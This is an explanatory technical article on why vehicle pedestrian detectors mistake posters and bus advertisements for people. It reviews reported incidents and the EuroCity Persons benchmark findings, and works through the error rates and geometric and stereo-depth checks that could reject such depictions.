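# Hand-written checks for telling real pedestrians from pictures of people

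## Why a car brakes for a picture of a person

Pedestrian detection is the task of finding people in images from a vehicle's cameras early enough for the vehicle to slow down or stop. Driverless cars depend on it, and so does automatic emergency braking, a function in many ordinary cars that brakes without the driver when it predicts a collision. Vehicles do this with a detector, a trained neural network that marks objects in a camera image and gives each a class, such as "pedestrian" or "bus", and a confidence score. Detectors also mark depictions as people. A depiction is something that looks like a person to a camera but is not one. Streets contain many of them, including prints, screen images, projections, cut-outs and mannequins. Reflections in shop windows are a separate matter, since a real person stands somewhere in front of the glass. One remedy is to leave the detector unchanged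 and add hand-written checks to its output. A hand-written check is an explicit test, chosen by engineers rather than learned by the network, that a detection must pass before the system acts on it.

In early 2026, John McDermid, professor of software engineering at the University of York, gave a widely repeated example of the problem. He said a driverless car had made an emergency stop because its software misclassified pictures on the side of a bus as people in the road. The pictures were life-size images of actors, advertising the film *The Man from U.N.C.L.E.* University of York's *Expert Reaction* (2019) introduces McDermid as director of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which works on the safety of autonomous systems.

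McDermid spoke at a press briefing at the Science Media Centre in London on the day that Waymo, the American robotaxi company, announced a London pilot for April. The briefing was probably in late January, since Burnett (2026), in *Mind the cab*, reported on Waymo's plans on 30 January. The centre's own page, *Driverless taxis coming to London*, lists McDermid among four speakers and does not mention the bus. The story reached the public through the Daily Telegraph, and other outlets repeated it. Guessing Headlights' *Waymo Panic-Stopped at a Bus Ad* quotes him, by way of the Daily Mail, as telling the Telegraph that "to an AI, it was human beings". According to DM News' *Driverless Car Slams Brakes After Mistaking Bus Advert for Pedestrians*, which also draws on the Telegraph, there were no reports of injuries.

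None of these accounts gives the car's operator, its sensors or the date. Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster relaying the Express, places the event on a London street. The film came out in 2015 and bus advertisements usually run for some weeks around a release, which suggests the event happened in 2015 or soon after, but nobody has confirmed this.

Several headlines and articles named Waymo without evidence. Guessing Headlights put the company in its headline but acknowledged in the article that McDermid had never named it. The same article notes that the name Waymo dates only from December 2016. Waymo's statements also make a London incident unlikely. In March 2026 the company told a reporter for The National's *Are driverless cars the answer to London's chaotic roads?* (2026) that it had driven in the city since late 2025 "with trained specialists operating the vehicles". A later Sky News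 report, reproduced in Black Country Radio's *Autonomous robo-taxis now driving themselves on British streets*, says Waymo had handed control to the cars only in the preceding few weeks, so people were still driving them in London at the time of the briefing.

The bus story is one expert's recollection, without footage or a vehicle log. It is still credible because the error is an ordinary one. Published error analyses of detectors list mistaking pictures of people for real people as a category of error.

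### The radio host on the Sydney buses

A better documented case comes from Sydney. In September 2020, buses there carried a large picture of Ben Fordham, a breakfast radio host, and a Tesla reportedly kept stopping for it. The car was running Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance function, which steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. B&T's *Tesla Autopilot Amusingly Confuses Ben Fordham's Bus Poster Ad As Real Pedestrian* (2020) quotes Fordham saying on air that the computer "thinks that I'm a pedestrian as opposed to a poster". Fordham was not in the car, so his secondhand account would be weak evidence on its own.

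David Jones, an Australian engineer who runs the electronics channel EEVblog, posted a video about the incident on 27 September. Automotive World's *The limits of computer vision are coming into sharp focus* reports his explanation that his car's Autopilot had mistaken the picture for a pedestrian and stopped. EFTM's *Ben Fordham can stop Tesla traffic all over town* (2020) cites a tweet according to which the system treated the figure as someone about to step out from behind the bus.

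The reports refer to "Tesla cars", but the only identifiable vehicle is Jones's. They also differ on whether the picture was on the back or the side of the bus. Only the car's internal data could settle why it braked, though a driver who sees his car stop beside a poster has good reason to blame the poster. Cars sometimes brake needlessly next to real people too. In *Tesla safety system fail causes crash in Sydney*, Stopford describes a Tesla Model Y that braked sharply beside a pedestrian standing on a narrow median strip, and a collision followed. The pedestrian was real, so any mistake was in predicting what the person would do or in deciding to brake.

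A pedestrian detector responds to anything that looks broadly like a person. It does not match faces to identities, so EFTM is wrong to attribute the poster incident to a "facial recognition feature". EFTM also attributes it to Tesla's use of cameras instead of lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. That is at best a partial explanation, as the steps between the camera and the brakes show.

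### From the camera image to the brakes

A driverless car typically carries cameras, lidar and radar, which feed a central computer that decides on steering and braking. Each image goes through several stages of processing before the computer makes that decision.

The car first detects pedestrians with a neural network. To train the network, engineers collect many street images in which annotators have drawn a box around each person. The network produces its own boxes and scores, and a training procedure compares them with the annotators' boxes and adjusts the network's internal weights to shrink the difference. Over many repetitions, the network becomes very good at linking certain patterns of pixels (a head above shoulders, the outline of legs, the folds of a coat) to the label "pedestrian". Ordinary training of this kind rewards a match in appearance and doesn't test whether the figure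 is a solid, living person.

A camera flattens whatever is in front of it, so a life-size print of a man, facing the camera from twenty metres away, covers about as many pixels as the man himself would, with the same outline and face. Stockholm University's *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (2024), which draws on video recordings of self-driving cars, reports that the software sorts the road into abstract categories and counts every human-shaped blob on the video as a pedestrian.

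Requiring a higher confidence score would tend to discard a real woman at dusk, half hidden by a parked van, before it discarded a film star in an advertisement. The score reflects how closely a patch of image resembles the people in the training set, and the advertising photograph is an easier match because it is sharp, well lit and unobstructed.

In the next stage, tracking, the software links detections from one frame to the next, treats them as one object, and estimates its position and speed. Many trackers ignore a detection until it has appeared in several frames. This removes flickers but not posters, which look much the same in every frame. A contributor to the EEVblog forum recalls an early example of this problem from a test of a camera-guided bus. Drying pavement formed a pattern of horizontal lines that held steady from frame to frame, and the software classed it as a stopped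 car and commanded emergency braking. This is an anecdote from memory, but it illustrates that a detection can persist across frames without being a real obstacle.

Tracking can also fail in the opposite way, by losing a real object. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a robotaxi that was following an articulated bus, tracked its front half, ignored its back half and hit it. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) examines how a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian and then dragged her. The car could have avoided hitting her if it had responded as soon as she was in its lane, but it did not track her accurately and braked hard only after the impact. The paper argues that good sensors and fast reactions only make safety possible, and that classification and tracking must be robust too.

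Sensor fusion then combines the camera's findings with those of the other sensors. One might expect lidar or radar to expose a picture immediately, and with a projection on an empty road they may well do so, since nothing solid stands there. A picture on a bus has a bus behind it. Radar and lidar both report a large solid object at about the distance where the camera has found a person, and a system that asks only whether something is there will take this as confirmation. To catch the error, the fusion stage has to ask a narrower question, about the shape of the surface inside the detector's box. (The Teslas of 2020 also carried a forward radar, so the Sydney car was not relying on cameras alone.)

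The last steps are prediction and braking. The software forecasts where each tracked object will be over the next few seconds and brakes if a forecast crosses the car's own path. The object's class matters a great deal here, because a bus in the next lane will probably stay in its lane, whereas a pedestrian in the same spot could step sideways at any moment. That may be why a car can stop for a picture of a person on a bus when it would have driven past the bare bus without slowing. It also fits the tweet about the Sydney figure "about to step out".

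A car has little time to check whether a figure is a real person before it must brake. At 50 km/h it covers about 14 metres a second, and hard braking at 8 metres per second squared stops it in about 12 metres. If a figure appears 20 metres ahead, the system has 8 metres, or a little under 0.6 seconds, to decide. That is 17 frames at 30 frames a second, so a check that needs a full second of video would come too late.

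### Where a check can sit

Engineers can insert a hand-written check at any of these stages, and the stage determines what information the check can use. Directly after the detector, it has one image and one box. In the tracker, it can use the object's recent history, but that history takes time to build up. At the fusion stage, it can compare the box with measured distances. Just before the brakes, it can also use the car's speed and how close the predicted collision is.

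Where a check runs also determines how much damage a wrong answer does. The simplest response to a failed check is a veto, which discards the detection. A veto directly after the detector removes the figure from every later stage, so the tracker never builds a history of it and there is no pedestrian detection to confirm against the lidar data. A check close to the braking decision changes only that decision and leaves the figure in the system's model of the road.

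The checks fall into three families. Depth and geometry checks test whether a figure stands on the ground and has the size and solid shape of a person at that distance. Motion checks compare its movement over several frames with the way people move; an actor printed on the side of a bus moves at the speed of the bus without swinging his legs. Context checks test whether a person could be where the figure appears, for instance inside the outline of a bus or high on a hoarding. Each check relies on a generalisation about people that some real people don't fit. A child on her father's shoulders has no feet on the ground, a man waiting at the kerb may not move for a minute, and a driver whose car has broken down may be walking along a motorway.

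Researchers at the University of Southern California have written broadly similar rules for testing perception software. Jyo Deshmukh, a computer scientist there and a former Toyota engineer, told road.cc that his group wanted such software to satisfy a set of "sanity conditions" before deployment. The group wrote the conditions in Timed Quality Temporal Logic, a formal language that can describe how detections should behave over a run of video frames, and then searched footage for violations. The most common faults were missed or misclassified objects. A rule that discards pedestrian detections on a live road must be wrong much less often than one that only reports faults to engineers during testing.

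### What a small error rate costs

A false positive occurs when the system detects a pedestrian where there is none, as it did with the actors on the bus. A false negative occurs when it misses or discards a real pedestrian. Checks are meant to reduce false positives, but each one also adds some false negatives.

False positives can cause collisions. Prospect's *The driverless car delusion* reports that early test cars stopped suddenly for things like a plastic bag blowing across the road, which led to several rear-end collisions because the drivers behind had rightly seen no danger. McDermid made the same point about surprised drivers, and The Autopian describes a rear-end collision in China after a Li Auto car apparently braked for vans on a billboard. Attackers can also provoke such stops on purpose. Schneier's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* reprints an abstract in which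 researchers report making a Tesla brake by projecting a pedestrian onto the road. DM News judged the bus car's stop preferable to the alternative, which is hard to dispute for a single encounter, since a needless stop may cause a crash but driving on towards a real person very probably will.

The balance between the two errors depends on how common depictions are. Suppose a detector marks 1,000 real pedestrians and 20 depictions, and a check rejects 95 percent of the depictions and only 1 percent of the real people. The check removes 19 depictions and 10 real people, so more than a third of the 29 figures it rejects are real people.

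If the check discards 95% of pictures and 1% of real pedestrians, it will discard more pedestrians than pictures whenever pedestrians outnumber pictures by more than 95 to 1. With 100,000 pedestrians and 100 pictures, it would discard 1,000 pedestrians and 95 pictures.

Missing a real pedestrian is also worse than stopping for a picture. If one missed pedestrian counts as much as a hundred needless stops, and each of the 19 pictures would have caused such a stop, the check does more good than harm only if it rejects fewer than about one in 5,300 real people. The limit is even stricter if we account for the many pictures that would never have caused a stop because they hang on walls well away from the car's path.

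These figures are somewhat less worrying because a car gets many images of the same pedestrian. If errors were independent from frame to frame, a person missed in one frame would usually be detected in the next. But the errors are often not independent. For example, a check that rejects a man because a parked car hides his feet will keep rejecting him until his feet are visible.

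## How often detectors take pictures for people: the EuroCity Persons study

How much a check can help depends on how often detectors mistake depictions for people in ordinary streets. The main historical measurement comes from Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018), in *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*. The team, from the carmaker Daimler and Delft University of Technology, sent a car with a camera behind its windscreen through 31 cities in 12 European countries, by day and night and in all four seasons. They turned the recordings into a benchmark, a shared set of labelled images for comparing detectors, with over 47,300 images and over 238,200 labelled people.

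The team recorded 53 hours of video at 20 frames a second and kept every 80th frame, without picking out interesting scenes. Posters and shop windows should therefore appear in the images about as often as a driver would pass them. Annotators drew a box by hand around every visible pedestrian and rider. They labeled depictions, such as large posters, and reflections, such as those in shop windows, separately from real people. These labels let the researchers check whether a false positive was a picture of a person or something else, such as a tree trunk.

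Braun and colleagues then trained four detectors of the period on the daytime images. The best was Faster R-CNN, which first proposes many boxes that might contain a person and then classifies each one.

### Putting misses and false positives on one scale

To score a detector, the researchers compare its boxes with the annotators' boxes. A detection counts as correct if its overlap with a labelled person is more than half of the total area that the two boxes cover. A detection without a match is a false positive, and a labelled person without a match is a miss. This gives two rates:

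- miss rate = missed people ÷ all labelled people
- false positives per image = false positives ÷ number of images

Both depend on the confidence threshold, the score below which the system drops a detection. Raising it reduces false positives and increases misses, so neither rate means much without the other. Researchers therefore often use the log-average miss rate. They adjust the threshold to nine settings, from one false positive per hundred images to one per image, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. They read off the miss rate at each setting (m₁ to m₉) and take the geometric mean:

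log-average miss rate = exp[(ln m₁ + ln m₂ + … + ln m₉) ÷ 9]

For three miss rates of 5, 10 and 20 percent, the geometric mean is 10 percent. A lower score is better. The main test covered pedestrians more than 40 pixels tall and less than 40 percent hidden. The best version of Faster R-CNN scored 7.3 percent on this test, and the version whose errors the team later analysed scored 8.1 percent. The other three detectors, YOLOv3, SSD and R-FCN, scored 8.5, 10.5 and 12.1 percent.

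On a camera that takes 20 frames a second, a rate of 0.3 false positives per image means six false boxes every second, and a rate of 0.01 means one every five seconds. Most of these boxes would lie well away from the car's path. Braun and colleagues note that driver-assistance systems need to find only about 90 percent of pedestrians, as long as they raise essentially no false alarms. They argue that such systems do better than the benchmark suggests because nearby people are easier to detect (97 percent at 25 metres) and because geometry, tracking and additional sensors remove some of the false positives.

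### Pictures among the most confident errors

Braun and colleagues examined the mistakes Faster R-CNN made at 0.3 false positives per image and found that clothes, depictions and reflections were main sources of confusion with real pedestrians. They then sorted the false positives by type over a wide range of thresholds. Some were localisation errors, in which the box touches a real person or a region excluded from the test, but fits badly or duplicates another box. The rest were confusions, in which the detector marked something else. They divided the confusions into depictions and reflections, small background objects, and background objects more than 80 pixels tall.

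At a loose threshold, with six false positives per image, localisation errors made up about 60 percent of false positives. At a strict one, with about one false positive in 250 images, they made up about 40 percent. Confusions, which made up the rest, rose from about 40 to about 60 percent, and the share of depictions and reflections among them also grew. The authors plot this growth but give no percentage in the text. At the strict threshold, depictions and reflections must make up less than 60 percent of all false positives, since some confusions involve background objects. The authors count depictions and reflections among the hardest errors to get rid of. This fits the high confidence scores that detectors tend to give sharp, well-lit posters.

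Although the share of confusions grows as the threshold gets stricter, their number falls, because the total number of false positives drops by a factor of 1,500 between the two ends of the range. The daytime test set has about 12,000 images, so one error in 250 images amounts to roughly 48 false positives, of which fewer than 30 are confusions. The shares at the strict end therefore rest on a few dozen cases. A strict enough threshold leaves few depictions, but it also discards real pedestrians, and it removes many other kinds of error before it removes the posters.

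Some of the remaining errors are large enough in the image to matter to a driver. At 0.3 false positives per image, about three quarters of the false positives were less than 80 pixels tall. A person 1.7 metres tall covers 100 pixels on this camera at 25 metres, and 80 pixels at about 31 metres. Braun and colleagues report that depictions, reflections and clothes also produced high-scoring errors taller than 80 pixels. Errors that size would correspond to people within about 30 metres of the car.

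The analysis counts depictions and reflections together, although a reflection in a window can reveal a real person nearby. It also gives their share of the detector's errors, but not the fraction of all posters that the detector mistook for people, which would require counting the posters in the images.

The published numbers allow a rough estimate of the ratio of pedestrians to depictions mistaken for people. At 0.3 false positives per image, the test set would yield about 3,600 false positives, of which at most 60 percent, or about 2,200, should be confusions of any kind. The same images contain about 48,000 pedestrians, so real people probably outnumber mistaken depictions by more than twenty to one, and perhaps by much more, since many confusions are ordinary background. At 22 to one, a check that rejects 95 percent of depictions and 1 percent of real people would discard 22 real people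 for every 95 depictions.

These results are for detectors from 2018, and newer ones may well make fewer such errors. The tendency to give pictures of people high scores is more likely to persist than the error rates are, because it comes from training a network on appearance.

### Ignoring a poster or counting it as a mistake

A benchmark's labelling policy determines whether mistaking a poster for a person counts as an error. In *CityPersons*, Zhang, Benenson and Schiele present an earlier benchmark with 5,000 images from 27 cities and about 35,000 labelled people. They asked annotators to search each image for "fake humans", including people on posters, statues, mannequins and reflections, and to mark them as regions to ignore. The network gets no negative examples (background samples that teach it what to leave unmarked) from these regions during training, and detections there do not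 count as mistakes during testing.

Braun and colleagues chose the stricter policy and counted detections of depictions and reflections as false positives, because such errors matter in a vehicle. They add that the labels make it easy to apply the lenient policy instead.

Under the CityPersons policy, training doesn't penalize the network for giving a poster a high score. It doesn't label the poster as a person either, but a poster can look enough like a real person to score high anyway. The test result doesn't reveal this problem, because a detector that marks every poster can have the same log-average miss rate as one that marks none.

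If depictions count as ordinary background, training can correct the network when it marks one as a pedestrian. But the correction may be difficult to learn, because almost the same pattern of pixels is labelled "pedestrian" in one image and "background" in another. Unless the network learns to use some other difference, such as the frame around the figure, it may give lower scores to real people who look similar. The test also penalises detections of posters under this policy, but the final score combines them with other errors, such as badly placed boxes and detections of tree trunks.

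Results for cyclists and other riders give an idea of how much ignoring one kind of error can lower a detector's measured miss rate. Braun and colleagues found that the same detector had a log-average miss rate of 9.4 percent when they ignored cases in which it had marked a rider as a pedestrian, and 11.0 percent when they counted those cases as errors. They did not publish the corresponding pair of scores for depictions.

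There are good reasons to ignore some regions, such as dense crowds, where annotators cannot box every person separately. A network that learns to treat a crowd as background learns something false and dangerous. Zhang and colleagues improved their detector by 1.33 percentage points on an older benchmark by keeping such regions out of the negative examples, and Braun and colleagues found a gain of 1.5 points on theirs. These results support ignoring crowds and doubtful figures, but they provide little evidence about posters, which annotators can usually identify with confidence.

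Later work on CityPersons shows that a detector can score well and still produce many false positives. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) trained 44 networks. The paper's 2022 copyright notice suggests that these are not current designs. For each network, they found the threshold at which it missed the fewest clearly visible pedestrians within about 22 metres, a distance they derived from emergency braking at 30 km/h. They then counted "ghost detections", which are false positives unrelated to any nearby pedestrian.

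At that threshold the networks missed at most 0.29 percent of the near pedestrians, or one person out of 348, but even the best network produced 0.48 ghost detections per image. That figure presumably excludes detections on posters that CityPersons marks as regions to ignore. The log-average miss rate was a poor guide to the number of ghost detections, since the network with the fewest belonged to the design with the worst average score.

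### Posters with the wrong label

The strict policy works only if the labels are right. Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025), in *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, examined 78 road-scene datasets and drew the published labels over sample images. In EuroCity Persons, they found the label "person-group-far-away" on human figures on posters, reflections on car bodies and passengers behind bus windows. They list 17 classes in the annotation files, and none is for depictions, though the files may record depictions in some other field.

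Braun and colleagues treat groups whose members annotators cannot tell apart as regions to ignore, so a detection on a poster with this label would probably be neither rewarded nor penalized. EuroCity Persons would in effect treat that poster as CityPersons does. Huang and colleagues worry that such labels could reward a detector for finding people who do not exist, which may overstate the problem.

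It is unclear how much this affects the error analysis, because the survey shows examples without counting them. The examples must also come from the training and validation images, since Braun and colleagues withhold the labels of the test images on which they measured the errors. If the test set has the same fault, some detections of posters were left out of the error count, and the true share of depictions is higher than the one they plotted.

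Braun and colleagues tested what happens when figures like these enter the training data as pedestrians. They took the 11,000 highest-scoring false positives of a half-trained detector, labelled them as real people and trained Faster R-CNN on the result. Its log-average miss rate rose from 9.4 to 12.7 percent. Adding twice as many false boxes at random places made no difference, so wrong labels do the most harm on things that already look like people.

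### Training a network to recognise pictures

Annotators can tell a poster from a person, so a network might learn to do so too. Braun and colleagues suggested training detectors on depictions and reflections as separate classes, so that the network would have to choose between "pedestrian" and "depiction" for each figure. Braun, Krebs and colleagues repeated the suggestion in the journal version, *EuroCity Persons* (2019), but neither version tested it.

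The closest evidence in the EuroCity Persons study again comes from riders. With riders detected as pedestrians counted as errors, training the detector on riders as an additional class lowered the log-average miss rate for pedestrians from 11.0 to 10.3 percent. The detector confused fewer riders with pedestrians, so at any rate of false positives it could use a lower threshold and find more of the real pedestrians. The extra class recovered a little under half of the 1.6 points between the strict and lenient scores. It helped even though the training data contained ten times as many pedestrians as riders, which is encouraging for a class as rare as depictions.

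The improvement is small, and some of it may be due to chance, because Braun and colleagues report one value for each set-up. Feifel and colleagues trained one network design 11 times on the smaller CityPersons set, and its best run beat its average by 0.7 points, as much as the whole gain from the rider class.

Riders are also easier to tell from pedestrians than posters are, because a cyclist's bicycle is visible in the picture. The evidence that a life-size print of a standing man is not a real person lies mostly outside the figure, in the edge of the poster or the windows of the bus around it. A detector that concentrates on the figure will miss this evidence, so Braun and colleagues called for networks that make more use of the whole scene.

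Another approach is to keep the classes unchanged and train the network more on the negative examples it gets most wrong. The study tested a general version of this called online hard example mining, which picks out the candidate boxes with the largest current errors and trains the network mainly on those. A poster with a high pedestrian score would be an obvious choice. R-FCN scored 12.1 percent with this technique and 12.2 percent without it. The technique selects every kind of difficult example, so the result does not rule out that a collection of posters would help, but it gives little reason to expect a large gain from hard negatives alone.

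Training on hard negatives can also make a detector miss real people. Braun and colleagues deleted a quarter of the pedestrian labels from the training data, so many real people were treated as background. The miss rate of R-FCN rose by 1.7 points without hard example mining and by 3.0 points with it. Detecting an unlabelled pedestrian counts as a large error in training, and hard example mining trains the network more strongly to ignore her.

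A depiction class could go wrong in a similar way. If annotators label some real people as pictures, or if the network learns that a figure inside a rectangle is usually a picture, the network may label a passenger stepping out through a bus door as a picture. The effect would be the same as a mistaken veto, but the error would be harder to trace because no engineer wrote the rule that caused it. Tests of such a class would need to report both how many real pedestrians it labels as depictions and how many posters it catches.

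Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Full-Stage Refined Proposal Algorithm for Suppressing False Positives*, argue that training alone cannot solve the problem of false positives, because a finite set of images never covers everything a camera will record on the street. For instance, a network trained on paper posters might encounter its first video screen in traffic. They therefore change the training and also add tests when the detector is running. In training, their method examines the candidate boxes more carefully before the network learns from them. At run time, it can pass the candidates through an additional pedestrian classifier, or it can split each box, score the parts as well as the whole, and discard candidates whose parts do not look enough like parts of a person.

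Guo and colleagues report that different combinations of these steps vary in how well they remove false positives and how much computation they need. The method is meant to remove false positives in general, and the split-box test should work best on objects that resemble a person only in outline, such as a post with a sign on top. A printed picture of an actor has a head and legs in the right places, so it would probably pass the test as easily as a real person would.

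## Size, ground-contact and depth checks on a bus advertisement

An actor pictured on a bus advertisement has the same body parts as a real person, but the picture is flat and the actor's feet rarely touch the road. Geometric checks rely on these differences. Braun and colleagues suggest that a system can remove some false positives by requiring pedestrians to stand on the ground and to have a plausible height for their distance. Mannion (2019), in *Vulnerable road user detection*, recommends the same ground-contact rule, citing Braun and colleagues. Neither Mannion nor Braun and colleagues measured how many pictures the rule removes, or how many real people it removes by mistake.

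The scene in this worked example is invented, and its numbers are calculated, not measured. A camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels sits 1.5 m above a flat road and points straight ahead. An object one metre tall therefore covers 100 pixels at 10 m and 50 pixels at 20 m. A bus stands across the road 15 m ahead, with a life-size print of a man on its side, like the actors in McDermid's story. The man is 1.75 m tall, and his shoes are 0.5 m above the road. The detector marks him as a pedestrian. *bAdvertisement* (2022) shows a detector doing the same with the people in a real bus advertisement.

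### Working out a figure's height from its feet

A single camera doesn't measure distance, but the ground-plane assumption makes it possible to calculate one. The assumption is that the road is flat and that people's feet touch it. With a level camera, feet on the road appear below the horizon, and the farther away they are, the closer to the horizon they appear. For a camera at height h with focal length f:

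distance = f × h ÷ (pixels from the horizon down to the feet)

height = distance × (height of the box in pixels) ÷ f

The printed man's shoes are 1.0 m below the camera, which at 15 m puts them 66.7 pixels below the horizon. The top of his head is 50 pixels above it, so the box is 116.7 pixels tall. The first formula gives a distance of 1,000 × 1.5 ÷ 66.7, or 22.5 m, which is 7.5 m behind the side of the bus. A figure that covers 116.7 pixels at 22.5 m would be 2.63 m tall. The check rejects him because its limit is 2.1 m, a height very few people exceed.

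The two formulas combine into one. If the feet are at height e above the road, then

apparent height = true height × h ÷ (h − e)

The true distance cancels out, so the print looks just as tall to the check from 40 m as from 10 m. Feet 0.5 m above the road multiply a figure's height by 1.5, and feet at or above the height of the camera have no matching point on the road at all, which is reason enough to reject the figure. The same formula applies to pictures and to real people:

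| Figure | True height | Feet above road | Apparent height | Result with a 2.1 m limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-size print | 1.75 m | 0.5 m | 2.63 m | rejected |
| Smaller print | 1.2 m | 0.5 m | 1.80 m | passes |
| Life-size print, low on the bus | 1.75 m | 0.2 m | 2.02 m | passes |
| Adult on a ledge | 1.75 m | 0.5 m | 2.63 m | rejected |
| Tall adult on a kerb | 1.9 m | 0.15 m | 2.11 m | rejected |
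| Passenger in a bus doorway | 1.75 m | 0.35 m | 2.28 m | rejected |

An advertiser could therefore accidentally produce a figure that passes the check, by printing it at two thirds of life size or by extending the picture to the bottom of the bus. The check also rejects some real people, including a tall man on an ordinary kerb, where many pedestrians wait before they cross.

If another sensor measures the distance, the system doesn't have to infer it from the feet and can instead calculate their height above the road. At a measured 15 m, feet 66.7 pixels below the horizon are 0.5 m above the road, whatever the size of the figure. A limit of, say, 0.3 m would also reject the smaller print and would accept the tall man on the kerb. It would still miss the print low on the bus and reject the adult on the ledge and the passenger in the doorway.

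### Pitch, slopes and hidden feet

Both versions of the check need the horizon's position in the image, which changes with the camera's pitch (the angle at which it points up or down). One degree of pitch shifts the scene by about 17.5 pixels. Suppose a real adult, 1.75 m tall, stands on the road 15 m away. His feet are 100 pixels below the horizon, and his box is as tall as the print's. If the car's nose dips by one degree and the software still uses the old horizon, his feet seem to be only 82.5 pixels below it. The check then calculates that he is 18.2 m away and 2.12 m tall, and rejects him. A car's nose dips when it brakes, so this error is most likely just after the car starts braking for him.

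If the nose instead rises by one degree, the printed man appears 2.08 m tall and passes the check. In the version that uses a measured distance, a one-degree error changes the calculated height of the feet by 0.26 m at 15 m, which is about half the difference between the print and a man on the road.

Slopes cause the same problem when the gradient changes between the car and the pedestrian. On a street that climbs evenly, both are on the same plane and the formulas still work. But if the road starts to climb by 2 percent just in front of the car, the ground at 15 m is 0.3 m above the plane used in the check, and the adult appears 2.19 m tall.

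A system with depth measurements can estimate the ground instead of assuming it. The detector in *Real-Time RGB-D based Template Matching Pedestrian Detection* (2016) selects depth points that probably belong to the ground and fits a plane to them with RANSAC, which generates many candidate planes from small random samples of the points and keeps the one that fits the most points. The paper describes this step as necessary only for a camera worn on a helmet, and treats the ground as fixed for a camera on a robot. A car also needs the estimate when it brakes hard or drives over the top of a hill, and a single plane may not be enough where the road bends upwards.

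Hidden feet are a more common problem. If a parked car hides the lower 0.9 m of the adult and the detector boxes only the visible part, the check treats his waist as his feet. It then calculates that he is 37.5 m away and slightly taller than 2.1 m, so it rejects a man who may be about to step out between two cars. Training can reduce this error. The boxes in EuroCity Persons cover the estimated full extent of each partly hidden person, so a detector trained on them will also estimate where the feet are. The check then depends on that estimate, and a small error in it has a large effect. Placing the feet 20 pixels too high makes the adult appear 1.81 m tall instead of 1.75 m but puts him 18.75 m away. At the measured distance, feet at that position in the image would be 0.3 m above the road.

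### Fitting a plane to the figure

A flatness check doesn't need the feet. The system fits a plane to the depth measurements inside the figure's outline and calculates the residual, the typical distance between the measured points and the plane. For a print, the residual is only measurement error. For a man facing the camera, it also includes the relief of his body, about 0.25 m between the parts nearest the camera and the edges of his outline. The plane can have any tilt, so the check also works on a bus parked at an angle.

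The outline matters because the detector's box also contains background. If a print is close to the rear edge of the bus, the corner of its box may include a wall 10 m farther away, and the points on that wall would keep the box's contents from looking flat.

Whether 0.25 m of relief is visible depends on the sensor. A stereo camera consists of two cameras side by side, separated by a distance called the baseline, b. A nearby point appears at different horizontal positions in the two images, and the difference in pixels is its disparity, d. The distance is

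Z = f × b ÷ d

A small error in disparity, δd, leads to an error in distance of about

δZ = Z² × δd ÷ (f × b)

The depth error grows with the square of the distance. Suppose the car in the example has stereo cameras 0.3 m apart and measures disparity to within a quarter of a pixel. The depth error is then 0.19 m at 15 m, already close to the relief of a body, and 0.37 m at 21 m, well above it.

The figure for 21 m matters most because a car needs roughly that distance to stop from 50 km/h. It travels 7 m during a 0.5-second delay before the brakes act, then another 14 m while braking at 7 metres per second squared. A check that only becomes reliable at 15 m cannot prevent a needless stop from that speed without also delaying the braking for a real person.

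Slower vehicles have an easier task. The system in *Autonomous Driving* (2020) measures the distance to pedestrians with a stereo camera and ignores anyone more than 15 m away, partly because its estimates of body posture become unreliable at that distance. Its vehicle never exceeds 20 km/h, a speed from which it would stop within about 5 m under the same assumptions.

Many stereo cameras also have a much shorter baseline than 0.3 m. With the 12 cm baseline of the sensors in *High-statistics pedestrian dynamics on stairways and their probabilistic fundamental diagrams* (2023), the camera in the example would have an error of 0.47 m at 15 m, and with a 6.3 cm baseline the error would be 0.89 m.

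### What averaging over pixels repairs

Averaging over the several thousand pixels that the figure covers does not remove the measurement error from the residual. Relief spread evenly over 0.25 m has a root-mean-square value of about 0.07 m, and because it is independent of the measurement error, the squares of the two add. At 15 m the real man therefore leaves a residual of √(0.19² + 0.07²), or 0.20 m, and the print leaves 0.19 m. To use so small a difference, the system would have to include an estimate of the measurement error accurate to within a few percent, and that error changes with the light and the texture of the surface.

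Averaging helps if it comes before the plane fit. The system can divide the figure into patches, average the depth in each, and fit the plane to the averages. If a patch has 100 depth readings with independent errors, the average has a tenth of the error of a single reading. The error falls from 0.19 m to about 0.02 m at 15 m, and from 0.37 m to about 0.04 m at 21 m. The relief of a body would then be clearly detectable at both distances.

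But neighbouring pixels rarely have independent errors. Stereo software usually finds disparity by comparing small blocks of the two images, so pixels whose blocks mostly overlap have mostly the same error. If groups of 25 pixels have the same error, a patch of 100 contains only four independent measurements. The error of the average is then about 0.09 m at 15 m and 0.18 m at 21 m, and the relief is again too small to detect. Adding more video frames may not help much, because the same coat often produces the same mismatch in each frame.

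Averaging also fails to remove errors that affect the whole figure. *High-statistics pedestrian dynamics on stairways* reports that the noise in its depth sensors was multiplicative and uniform across the image, so all distances were too long or too short by the same factor. This does little harm to a flatness check, because an error of 2 percent leaves a plane flat and changes the relief of a body by only half a centimetre. Errors that follow the shape of the figure are worse. Stereo software often smooths its depth maps to suppress noise, and too much smoothing can make a real person appear flat.

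### Tests on printed faces and posters

At close range, stereo depth works well on pictures of people. *Low cost enhanced security face recognition with stereo cameras* (2020) used a small network to judge from a depth map whether a face was real. The 12 trials with real faces scored between 0.55 and 0.91, and the 8 with printed faces scored between 0.13 and 0.43. These ranges do not overlap, but the two lowest-scoring real faces received the same result as the prints, "None", so the system apparently turned them away even in this small and favourable test.

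Depth is also much easier to measure on a face at half a metre than on a pedestrian at fifteen metres. The pedestrian is 30 times as far away, and the same camera's depth error would be 900 times as large.

The most recent evidence on posters comes from Karim, Samin and colleagues (2026), in *Less Than Meets the Eye*. They fitted a plane to the reference depth data for each photograph in a collection of photographed pictures, and kept only those with at least 90 percent of the points within one pixel of disparity from the plane. This left 119 photographs of posters, 88 of printed sheets, and others of screens.

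The tolerance of one pixel is also far too loose for traffic. In the bus scene, one pixel of disparity at 15 m corresponds to 0.75 m of depth, three times the variation in depth across a body, so every pedestrian would count as flat. A tolerance tight enough to avoid classifying real people as flat would presumably recognise fewer posters.

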